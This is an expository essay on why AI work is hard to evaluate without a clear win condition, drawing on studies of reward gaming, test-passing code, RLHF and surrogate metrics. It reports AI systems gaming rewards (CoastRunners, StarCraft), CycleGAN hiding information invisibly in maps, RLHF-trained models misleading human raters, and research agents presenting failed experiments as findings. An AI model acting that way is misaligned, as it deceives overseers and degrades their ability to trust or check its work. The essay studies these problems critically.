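In chess and Go, the score is whether the player won. Many video games also award points along the way, and researchers often train programs on these points because wins are too rare to learn from. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A win is easy to detect, but programs in training almost never achieve one, so researchers commonly reward them with the game's points, which come from killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring programs in a 2021 competition stayed near the entrance and killed monsters over and over.

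*Specification gaming* means raising the score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for making progress around it. The company assumed that a high score would reflect good racing. The program instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

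DeepMind (2020) explains that extra rewards like these can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest form, the designer gives every position a value, and the program gains or loses points as that value rises or falls. The targets in CoastRunners gave points on every lap of the lagoon. If the reward had instead been based on distance covered along the course, a full circle would add no points overall, because the boat would end up where it began.

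A similar loop appeared in the war game StarCraft II, where researchers rewarded programs for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that regenerate, so instead of destroying these units, the programs let the shields recover and attacked again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the programs found a way to break the simulator.

These cases are weaker evidence against judging by wins than they may seem, because anyone who checked whether the boat finished the race would have seen the problem at once. They do show what can happen when people replace a game's clear win condition with something easier to learn from.

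### Finding the flaws by replaying the game

A defender of the argument from games can reply, largely correctly, that people found every one of these flaws because games are so easy to inspect. When KataGo lost to the adversary, nobody disputed the result, even though KataGo had estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. Wang and colleagues published game records and put the adversary on a public server for a month. Other people confirmed the weakness, including KataGo's main developer, David Wu, and human players used the same strategy to beat several other engines. People testing the strategy could lose as many games as they liked without hurting anyone.

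But replaying a game exposes a flaw only if the flaw appears in that game and somebody recognises it. In the years before the attack, people had no reason to suspect the weakness from KataGo's ordinary games. Wang and colleagues had to train adversaries to produce examples, and training the second took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single V100, a processor used for AI.

In CoastRunners, the system scored better than a human, so the score gave no sign of a problem. People could see the problem because they could watch the boat and already knew what a race was supposed to look like. They judged the behaviour as well as the result, but the argument from games is supposed to cover systems whose behaviour people cannot follow. Redmond, for example, could watch AlphaGo's move 37 and still took it for a mistake at first.

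Sometimes even a careful look at a system's output doesn't show how it succeeded. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, an image program that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back into photographs. It was rewarded when the final photograph matched the original. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became plain grey on the map, yet the dots returned perfectly in the final photograph. The program had hidden them in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. Comparing the map with both photographs reveals that something is wrong, but a person who saw only the map would have found nothing unusual.

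## What happens when nobody can say what counts as winning?

People may fail to agree on whether a result is good because they want different things, or because they want the same thing and cannot tell whether they got it. Both problems can arise even when the work is finished and everyone can look at it.

### When people want different things

Suppose a city has to choose between two road plans. Plan A would save each commuter 10 minutes a day and displace 40 households. Plan B would save 6 minutes and displace nobody. Everyone accepts these forecasts. To compare the plans, people need a common unit, so let w be the number of minutes of each commuter's daily saving that someone would give up to keep one household in its home. Plan A is then worth 10 − 40w and plan B is worth 6, so A is better when

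10 − 40w > 6, which means w < 0.1

A tenth of a minute is six seconds. A resident who would give up three seconds per household (w = 0.05) values plan A at 8 and prefers it. A neighbour who would give up 12 seconds (w = 0.2) values plan A at 2 and prefers B. Neither is wrong about traffic or housing, so a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

Building the road wouldn't settle the disagreement either. If plan A saves 10 minutes and displaces 40 households, as forecast, both residents can keep their opinions, because the result confirms the forecast but doesn't show that the city chose well.

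Surprising results could change some minds. If plan A saved 12 minutes, the threshold for w would rise from 0.1 to 0.15, and people with weights in between would switch to A. If it saved only 5 minutes, plan B would be better for anyone who would rather not displace people. But facts alone can settle which plan is better only when one plan is at least as good as the other on everything people care about.

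Now suppose the city gives the job to an AI system that plans roads better than any engineer. Somebody has to choose w before the system can compare plans. If the council chooses 0.05, the system will recommend plan A and get a high score for it, while the neighbour thinks A is the worse plan. The system might still help by finding a plan C that saves 11 minutes and displaces nobody, which both residents would prefer. If no such plan exists, greater skill at planning won't help the council decide which weight to use. Go players never have this problem, because under the rules every point counts the same.

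The council can vote to settle what the city will build. The losing side may accept the vote as fair and still think the road was a mistake, much like the two sides in Rittel and Webber's example of the city that hired more police.

### When buyers can't tell what they bought

Sometimes people agree on what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Patients want treatment only if they need it, and car owners want a repair that fixes the fault at a fair price. Economists call such services *credence goods* when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), which introduced the idea, gives the example of removing an appendix. The operation is worthwhile only if the appendix is diseased, but the patient's experience afterwards is the same either way. To judge the surgeon, the patient would need to know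 what would have happened without the operation.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes several ways an expert can cheat a customer. A mechanic can do too little, do too much, or charge for work that never took place. The owner can often detect the first kind, because the car still won't start. But if the car runs well, the owner can't tell whether the mechanic replaced a working part. Someone who judges mechanics only by whether the car runs will therefore miss those who do too much.

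Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland (*Health Services as Credence Goods*, 2020). In 28 percent of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. An ordinary patient who agreed would have gone home with a sound tooth and no reason to complain. The researchers could count the bad recommendations only because they had established beforehand that the patient needed no treatment.

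Leike gives the similar example of nutritional supplements in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain harmful contaminants. Checking this takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only take the supplements and see how they feel. He notes that where buyers can't evaluate a product and governments barely regulate it, low-quality versions often flood the market.

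Whether something is a credence good depends on the judge as well as the product, since a laboratory can judge a supplement that a shopper can't. Similarly, a customer with five minutes may be unable to judge an AI system's work that an expert could evaluate in a week.

### Code that passes its tests

Code seems easy to judge because people can run it. Programmers write tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should, and AI developers often use the results as a score. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared this score with a fuller judgment of the code.

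METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, took an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR gave the tasks to an AI agent (a program that works through many steps on its own) built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. The agent had no access to the humans' tests, but its code passed them in 38 percent of attempts.

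METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that all of them needed more work before a project could accept them. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. That estimate is rough and based on very few cases. The reviewers were also not the projects' own maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

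A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), dealt with some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

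METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with 34 percent approval, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than test pass rates. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

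The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, errors that the tests had missed. (Benchmark tests can also fail code that works.) Other patches worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and competent people can disagree about such matters.

The 68 percent figure suggests that they do differ, since somebody had once judged all those human patches good enough. On average, the maintainers thought the human patches were 90 percent of the way to acceptance, so the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. They were also reviewing old versions of the projects without the usual automatic checks, so their everyday decisions may be more consistent.

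The main lesson of METR's study is that test results alone would have made the models' work look about twice as useful to the projects as the maintainers judged it to be. METR does not conclude that AI models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

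The maintainers could find the defects by reading the code, so the code was not a credence good for them. But badly organised code may run perfectly on the day of delivery, and a customer who can't read it will discover the problem only when somebody tries to change it.

### Faster or slower?

Speed should be easier to judge than quality, since a clock can measure it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial, tested whether AI tools made programmers faster. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

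Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and after finishing, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning 38 percent.

These developers knew their projects well, had done every task themselves, and recorded their own working hours. They also agreed on what "faster" meant. But no developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could see how long it would have taken the other way. The patient who had an appendix removed likewise can't see what would have happened without the surgery. Becker and colleagues could estimate AI's effect on the developers' speed only by comparing averages over many randomly assigned tasks.

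The finding about speed is already out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported on it in a February 2026 update. The table shows changes in working time, so a negative number means AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | −24% | |
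| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured later, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured later, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, and that the true saving was larger than these figures. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks AI helped with most. Other developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

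Developers who now say that AI makes them faster may well be right. The first trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about this even after doing the work, but not that they are still wrong. The second shows that within a year, the best available way to check their impressions no longer worked well, partly because the tools had become so popular.

### Judging an AI's research

Research has no win condition either, although parts of it have good tests. Agents have beaten human experts at improving a fixed metric, such as how quickly a small language model trains. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents perform when part of the job is deciding what counts as an answer.

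In one experiment, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the kind of data given to a model has changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6.

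The two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. But the agents dropped those ideas after weak experiments on small or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. A second system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made similar mistakes on one of the questions.

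Both main runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had little sense of how much they could do in the time left. A researcher writing in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* has a harsher impression, that AI systems often "barely try at all" on tasks that are very hard to check. That is one person's experience, and it would be difficult to tell from the finished papers which explanation is right.

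The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. Still, the faults were serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

This result partly supports the argument from games, because people could recognise poor research without a win condition. But these judges had spent months on the same question the agent was answering, and Kirgis and colleagues say that such grading takes experts days. The experiment also doesn't show whether the judges would have caught a subtly wrong paper, because neither agent produced one.

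### Training a model to please its judges

Judging is harder when the judges' verdicts are also used as the reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell whether a convincing answer is correct, this training could favour convincing answers over correct ones.

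*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that raters approved models' answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent on one version of the reading task, and from 30 to 48 percent on the programming task. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote.

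For a while this looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to fool people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, then examined the code. In the reading task, the program that gave the reward had no access to the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct. The model in training was given a passage cut so short that, in roughly 87 percent of cases, it did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model could improve its reward only by sounding better.

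Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups by using a newer model that could process the whole passage. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the study with human raters, and they did not dispute the general concern that training on people's approval gives models an incentive to mislead them. But the large increases that Wen and colleagues reported are now weak evidence of how often normal training has this effect.

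The flaws in the training don't explain why the raters did so badly before it, when they accepted 30 percent of the wrong programs despite being free to run them and write their own tests. More time or a second opinion from an AI might have helped, but the newest evidence on AI help is mixed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. With the kinds of AI help they tested, raters corrected the AI's mistakes less often, even when their overall accuracy improved.

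### What does agreement between judges prove?

Leike has a good reply, which is that people judge work without a win condition every day. Companies decide whom to promote and whom to dismiss, and they have to evaluate employees' work in much less time than it took to do. If these evaluations produced no useful information, he argues, promotions and dismissals would be essentially random, and companies that skipped evaluation would outcompete those that didn't.

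This shows that employers can learn something about their staff, and Leike doesn't claim they learn everything. It is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, because a manager usually understands the job roughly as well as the employee, watches the person for months, and hears complaints from colleagues and customers. The company can also use its profits as a crude score.

His evidence from peer review is more precise. Separate NeurIPS committees agreed 77 percent of the time, which he calls incredibly high and compares with the 70 to 80 percent agreement among people rating answers for OpenAI.

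If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would both accept a paper 1/16 of the time and both reject it 9/16 of the time, so they would agree on 62.5 percent of papers. Agreement of 77 percent is clearly better than chance, but it is only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Most of the agreement is about papers that both committees reject. The first committee accepts about a quarter of papers. If the committees disagree on 23 percent of papers, then the second rejects about 11.5 percent that the first accepts, which is nearly half of the first committee's acceptances. Leike and Kirgis and colleagues describe much the same results from these experiments. Kirgis and colleagues cite them as a reason to distrust peer review, since about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second time.

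Leike also reports 94 percent agreement on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. If that means 94 percent of all submissions, it too needs a comparison with chance, because two committees that each picked 3 percent of the papers at random would agree just as often.

Agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if the judges made their mistakes independently. Suppose that every paper is either good or bad, and that each committee is right with probability p whatever the other decides. They then agree with probability

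p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.77, p has to be about 0.87 (or 0.13, if both committees are usually wrong). Being right 87 percent of the time would be respectable. But the committees can agree far more often than they are right if both admire the same fashionable method, overlook the same kind of error, or approve everything that sounds confident.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems may make this problem worse. Training on human feedback selects for research that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones people overlook. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they would all miss the same mistake.

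In the study by Wen and colleagues, raters judging programs agreed with one another more than with the correct answer. The correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the correlation between the raters' verdicts and the correct answer was 0.49. This is presumably because the raters relied on the same few simple tests.

Leike is right that a complete lack of agreement would be bad news, because committees that agreed no more often than chance could hardly be judging papers by their quality. Agreement above chance shows that the judges are responding to something they have in common, which may be quality. Unlike two Go players, two committees of the same conference don't have opposed interests, and an author whose paper both reject often thinks both got it wrong.

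The AI reviewers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues leave the same doubt. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But its verdicts are weak evidence of good judgment, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have reached the same ones.

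## What happens when the result takes years to arrive?

A reviewer can read a research paper as soon as it is finished, but the effects of a pension reform or a flood barrier take years to appear. Until then, people have no result to judge, even if they agree on what a good one would be.

The system keeps making decisions while earlier results are pending, so the number of decisions without a known result is roughly the number made each year times the delay in years. A bank whose AI system approves 100 five-year loans a week will have approved 26,000 before the first one falls due. If the system misjudges a certain kind of borrower, it can repeat the mistake across all 26,000. Some borrowers will default early, which gives the bank some evidence, but a loan that goes bad in its fourth year looks like a good one until then.

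### Thirty-one harvests

Suppose an AI system plans the planting on a farm. The farm's harvest typically varies from year to year by 10 percent of its average (one standard deviation), and the system truly raises the average by 5 percent. The effect is half the yearly variation, so the sample-size formula used earlier for engines gives

n = (2.8 × 2)² ≈ 31

The farmer therefore needs about 31 harvests, which take 31 years. An engine's lead of 100 Elo points takes about 100 games to establish, and two engines can easily play those in a day. The farmer's improvement is easier to distinguish from luck than the engine's lead, and it takes longer to establish only because each harvest takes a year.

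Thirty-one years is enough only if the farmer knows exactly what the average harvest would have been without the system. If the farmer has to learn this from other years, the same calculation gives about 63 years with the system and 63 without. By then the climate, the seeds and the soil would probably have changed, so the early harvests would provide little information about the farm at that point.

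Using the system on many farms at once helps. With 63 similar farms using it and 63 not, one year could provide as much information as 126 years on a single farm. Both groups would also have much the same weather, so a wet summer would not favour either. But adding farms does not speed up a slow effect. If the system's planting exhausts the soil over 20 years, the damage will still take 20 years to appear on 1,000 farms. Parallel trials are also impossible for some decisions, such as a central bank's, because a country has only one.

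### Seven weeks at the top

People may have replaced an AI system by the time they can judge its results. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times during a two-year study of the leading model.

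This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and people can keep using a model after another overtakes it. An old result may also be a good guide to a newer version that works in much the same way, but people need separate evidence that the two versions are similar enough. Go developers can get that evidence by playing the new version against the old one.

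### Judging by early signs

Since waiting has such serious drawbacks, people usually judge by a proxy they can measure sooner. Doctors check whether a tumour has shrunk before they know whether the patient will live longer, and schools look at test scores before their pupils have jobs. Statisticians call such a proxy a *surrogate*.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a good surrogate: once you know someone's surrogate, learning whether that person received the treatment should tell you nothing more about the final result. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final result, the criterion is

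P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Two pupils might have the same test score even though one was in a small class and the other in a large one. If test scores are a good surrogate for earnings, both pupils should expect to earn the same. But small classes might also teach pupils to work well with others, which the test doesn't measure. The pupil from the small class would then tend to earn more, and anyone judging small classes by test scores would miss part of the benefit.

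*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a surrogate also fails if an unmeasured factor influences both it and the final result. For example, people with a lot of free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to use it next year. Getting busy people to click more this week won't give them more free time, so it may not make them more likely to use the site next year.

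Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates so that fewer effects go unmeasured. Their method uses two sets of data. One is an experiment for which only early measurements exist, and the other is a set of records on different people that includes both early measurements and final results. From these records, the researchers estimate the average final result for people with particular early measurements s and background characteristics x:

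index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They calculate this *surrogate index* for everyone in the experiment. In a randomised experiment, the predicted long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the untreated group's. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra maths point goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect on the chance of finishing school is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

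This prediction depends on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the treated and untreated people don't differ in ways the researchers have failed to account for. Random assignment takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: the early measurements, taken together, meet Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same early measurements and background have the same final results, on average, in the experiment as in the older records.

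Athey and colleagues tested the method using nine years of employment records from GAIN, a job-training programme that California introduced in the 1980s for people on welfare. In Riverside, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. To see whether they could have predicted this, the researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

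| Data used from Riverside | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 9 months | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| First 6 years | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The Riverside programme got people into work quickly, but its effect faded. After 18 months, the raw figure was almost twice the true long-term effect, while the index was nearly right. After three months, however, the index was further off than the raw figure. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was long enough because they also had the nine-year result. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same 18 months of data are compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 percentage points to a gain of 12.4.

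They suggest building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests, so that people evaluating future job programmes would not have to wait nine years. This should work best for programmes that resemble the old ones. But people hope superhuman AI will find plans nobody has tried, and old records are least likely to be comparable to those plans. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning failed in a similar way when the adversary played unlike the opponents KataGo had learned from.

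### A heart drug that passed the early test

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients to see whether the extra beats would stop. In 1,727 of them, or 75 percent, one of three drugs worked. They then randomly assigned these patients to receive either the drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) puts the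 final count at 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

All these patients had done well on the early measure before the comparison began. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but also caused harm that this measure did not capture, which violates Prentice's criterion. Statisticians call it a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better results but worsens the final result.

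An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the harm. At the rates in the preliminary report, a doctor who gave these drugs to 20 such patients would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months, against 0.6 without the drugs. About one doctor in five would see no deaths. Any deaths would not look strange among people who had recently had heart attacks, and the heart recordings would be encouraging. Exposing the harm took a trial with hundreds of patients in each group.

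### How often do early results mislead?

CAST is famous because its result was shocking, which makes it a poor guide to how often surrogates fail. Online companies have much more experience with surrogates. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, in which they show a change to some users and not to others. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, although the companies care about results over longer periods.

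The experts largely agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction, even if their size changes. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment whose statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

Netflix's record is also good. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that a surrogate index led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual two-month result about 95 percent of the time. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79 percent of the two-month results showed no significant effect, and agreeing on those is fairly easy. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79 percent had a significant benefit at two months. The index identified 65 percent of all the changes that had such a benefit.

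Sigerson and colleagues also describe experiments whose results reversed over time. Facebook switched off several of its quality filters, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Either company would have drawn the wrong conclusion if it had stopped its experiment at the first measurement.

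A surrogate can also stop predicting the outcome when people try to raise it directly. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds users' activity on day 7 predicts their activity on day 60. A team could raise day 7 activity by sending users a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. An AI system rewarded on day 7 has an incentive to do the same.

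The experts' reassurance applies best to small changes in an existing product, where a company has many similar experiments to compare. The experts warn that simple surrogates may do badly for a new product or a radical change, and they admit that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop experiments with very bad early results, so nobody finds out how those would have ended. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

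### Breast screening with AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden ran long enough to compare an early measure with a later one. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it (Lund University). The program also marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading (HealthDay, 2026).

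The early measure was the number of cancers that screening found. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical work, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 for the whole trial, with 44 percent less reading for the radiologists.

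Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some tumours would never have caused trouble, and the program might find more of those while missing dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The counts below come from ecancer, a cancer news site.

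| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The slow result supported the early one. Women in the AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, and healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' interval cancer rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, according to the abstract on the Institut national du cancer's website in France. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but it does not show that AI-supported reading was better. If the observed rates are the true ones, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to detect the difference reliably.

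Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers, so the AI group had 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to develop the disease, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. Most of the extra cancers probably had undetected counterparts in the control group. Some of those may be found in later screening rounds, which would mean AI found such cancers early. Others might never cause symptoms, in which case women in the AI group with similar cancers had treatment they didn't need. The expert panel thinks the evidence favours a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

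Neither measure counts deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are closer than detected cancers to what women care about, but they are still a surrogate for deaths. Those may take many years to accumulate, and even 105,934 women may be too few to show a difference in them. Dr Lång, one of the trial's researchers, told Medical Dialogues that studies of future screening rounds would help establish the long-term benefits and risks.

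MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara, and version 2.1 has come out in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1 percent for the older one, but the two did about equally well on interval cancers. The comparison is a reason to expect that MASAI's result still holds, though the new version would send some different women to a second radiologist.

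### When experience teaches the wrong thing

Whether people who work with a system for years can judge it without a formal trial depends on the feedback they get. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if people get accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing, late or misleading. (Rittel and Webber's "wicked problems" are a different idea.) Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century doctor who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions were often right because he was spreading the disease himself.

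Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the skill of experts such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuitions under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Chess meets both conditions. Poker can too, because good play wins on average despite the luck. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition because the events are too irregular to predict.

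Delay undermines the second condition even where the cues exist. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer may hear about it two years and thousands of mammograms later, or never. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, and that their confidence is a poor guide to where they are skilled. A programmer who uses an AI system every day may soon learn to spot code that will crash, because it crashes within minutes, but gets almost no practice at spotting code that will be hard to change in five years.

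## What happens when the harm lies outside the score?

A farmer who waits 31 harvests will learn whether the yield has risen, but not whether fertiliser from the fields has killed the fish downstream. The dead fish are a *side effect*, a consequence that matters to someone but isn't counted in the score. Chess and Go players agree in advance to ignore anything that happens off the board. Elsewhere, a system can score very well while doing harm that the score leaves out, and that harm can grow as the system gets better at raising the score.

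### Dividing 100 units of effort

Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between two jobs. It puts x units into a job that people measure and y units into one that they don't. Both jobs have diminishing returns, so the score is √x, and the true value of the work is

V = √x + √y

The best split is 50/50. A system that only maximises its score will put everything into the first job.

| Split (x/y) | Score | Change in score | True value | Change in true value |
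|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 7.07 | | 14.14 | |
| 75/25 | 8.66 | +22.5% | 13.66 | −3.4% |
| 90/10 | 9.49 | +34.2% | 12.65 | −10.6% |
| 99/1 | 9.95 | +40.7% | 10.95 | −22.6% |
| 100/0 | 10.00 | +41.4% | 10.00 | −29.3% |

A weak optimiser that gets only as far as 75/25 does little harm. Most of the damage comes near the end, where shifting the last unit of effort adds only 0.05 to the score but takes 1 away from the unscored job. A company that tried five systems, one for each row of the table, and kept the one with the highest score would be keeping the worst system.

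The system's earlier record may give no warning. If the system starts at 10/90, the true value is 12.65, and moving towards 50/50 raises both the score and the true value. People who check during this period will correctly conclude that a higher score means better work. Past 50/50, the score keeps rising but the true value falls.

The size of the harm depends on how much people need the unscored thing. Suppose the true value is log x + log y instead (natural logarithms), which suits something people can't do without, such as clean water. Each halving of y then does as much harm as the one before. The value is 7.8 at 50/50, 4.6 at 99/1 and about zero at 99.99/0.01, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero.

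A more capable system may also have more effort to spend. If value grows with the square root of effort, a system that puts 200 units into the scored job and none into the other produces a true value of 14.14, the same as the original system at its best split. With more than 200 units, it leaves people better off than before, even though it neglects the second job. If value grows with the logarithm of effort, no amount of extra effort on the first job can make up for putting nothing into the second.

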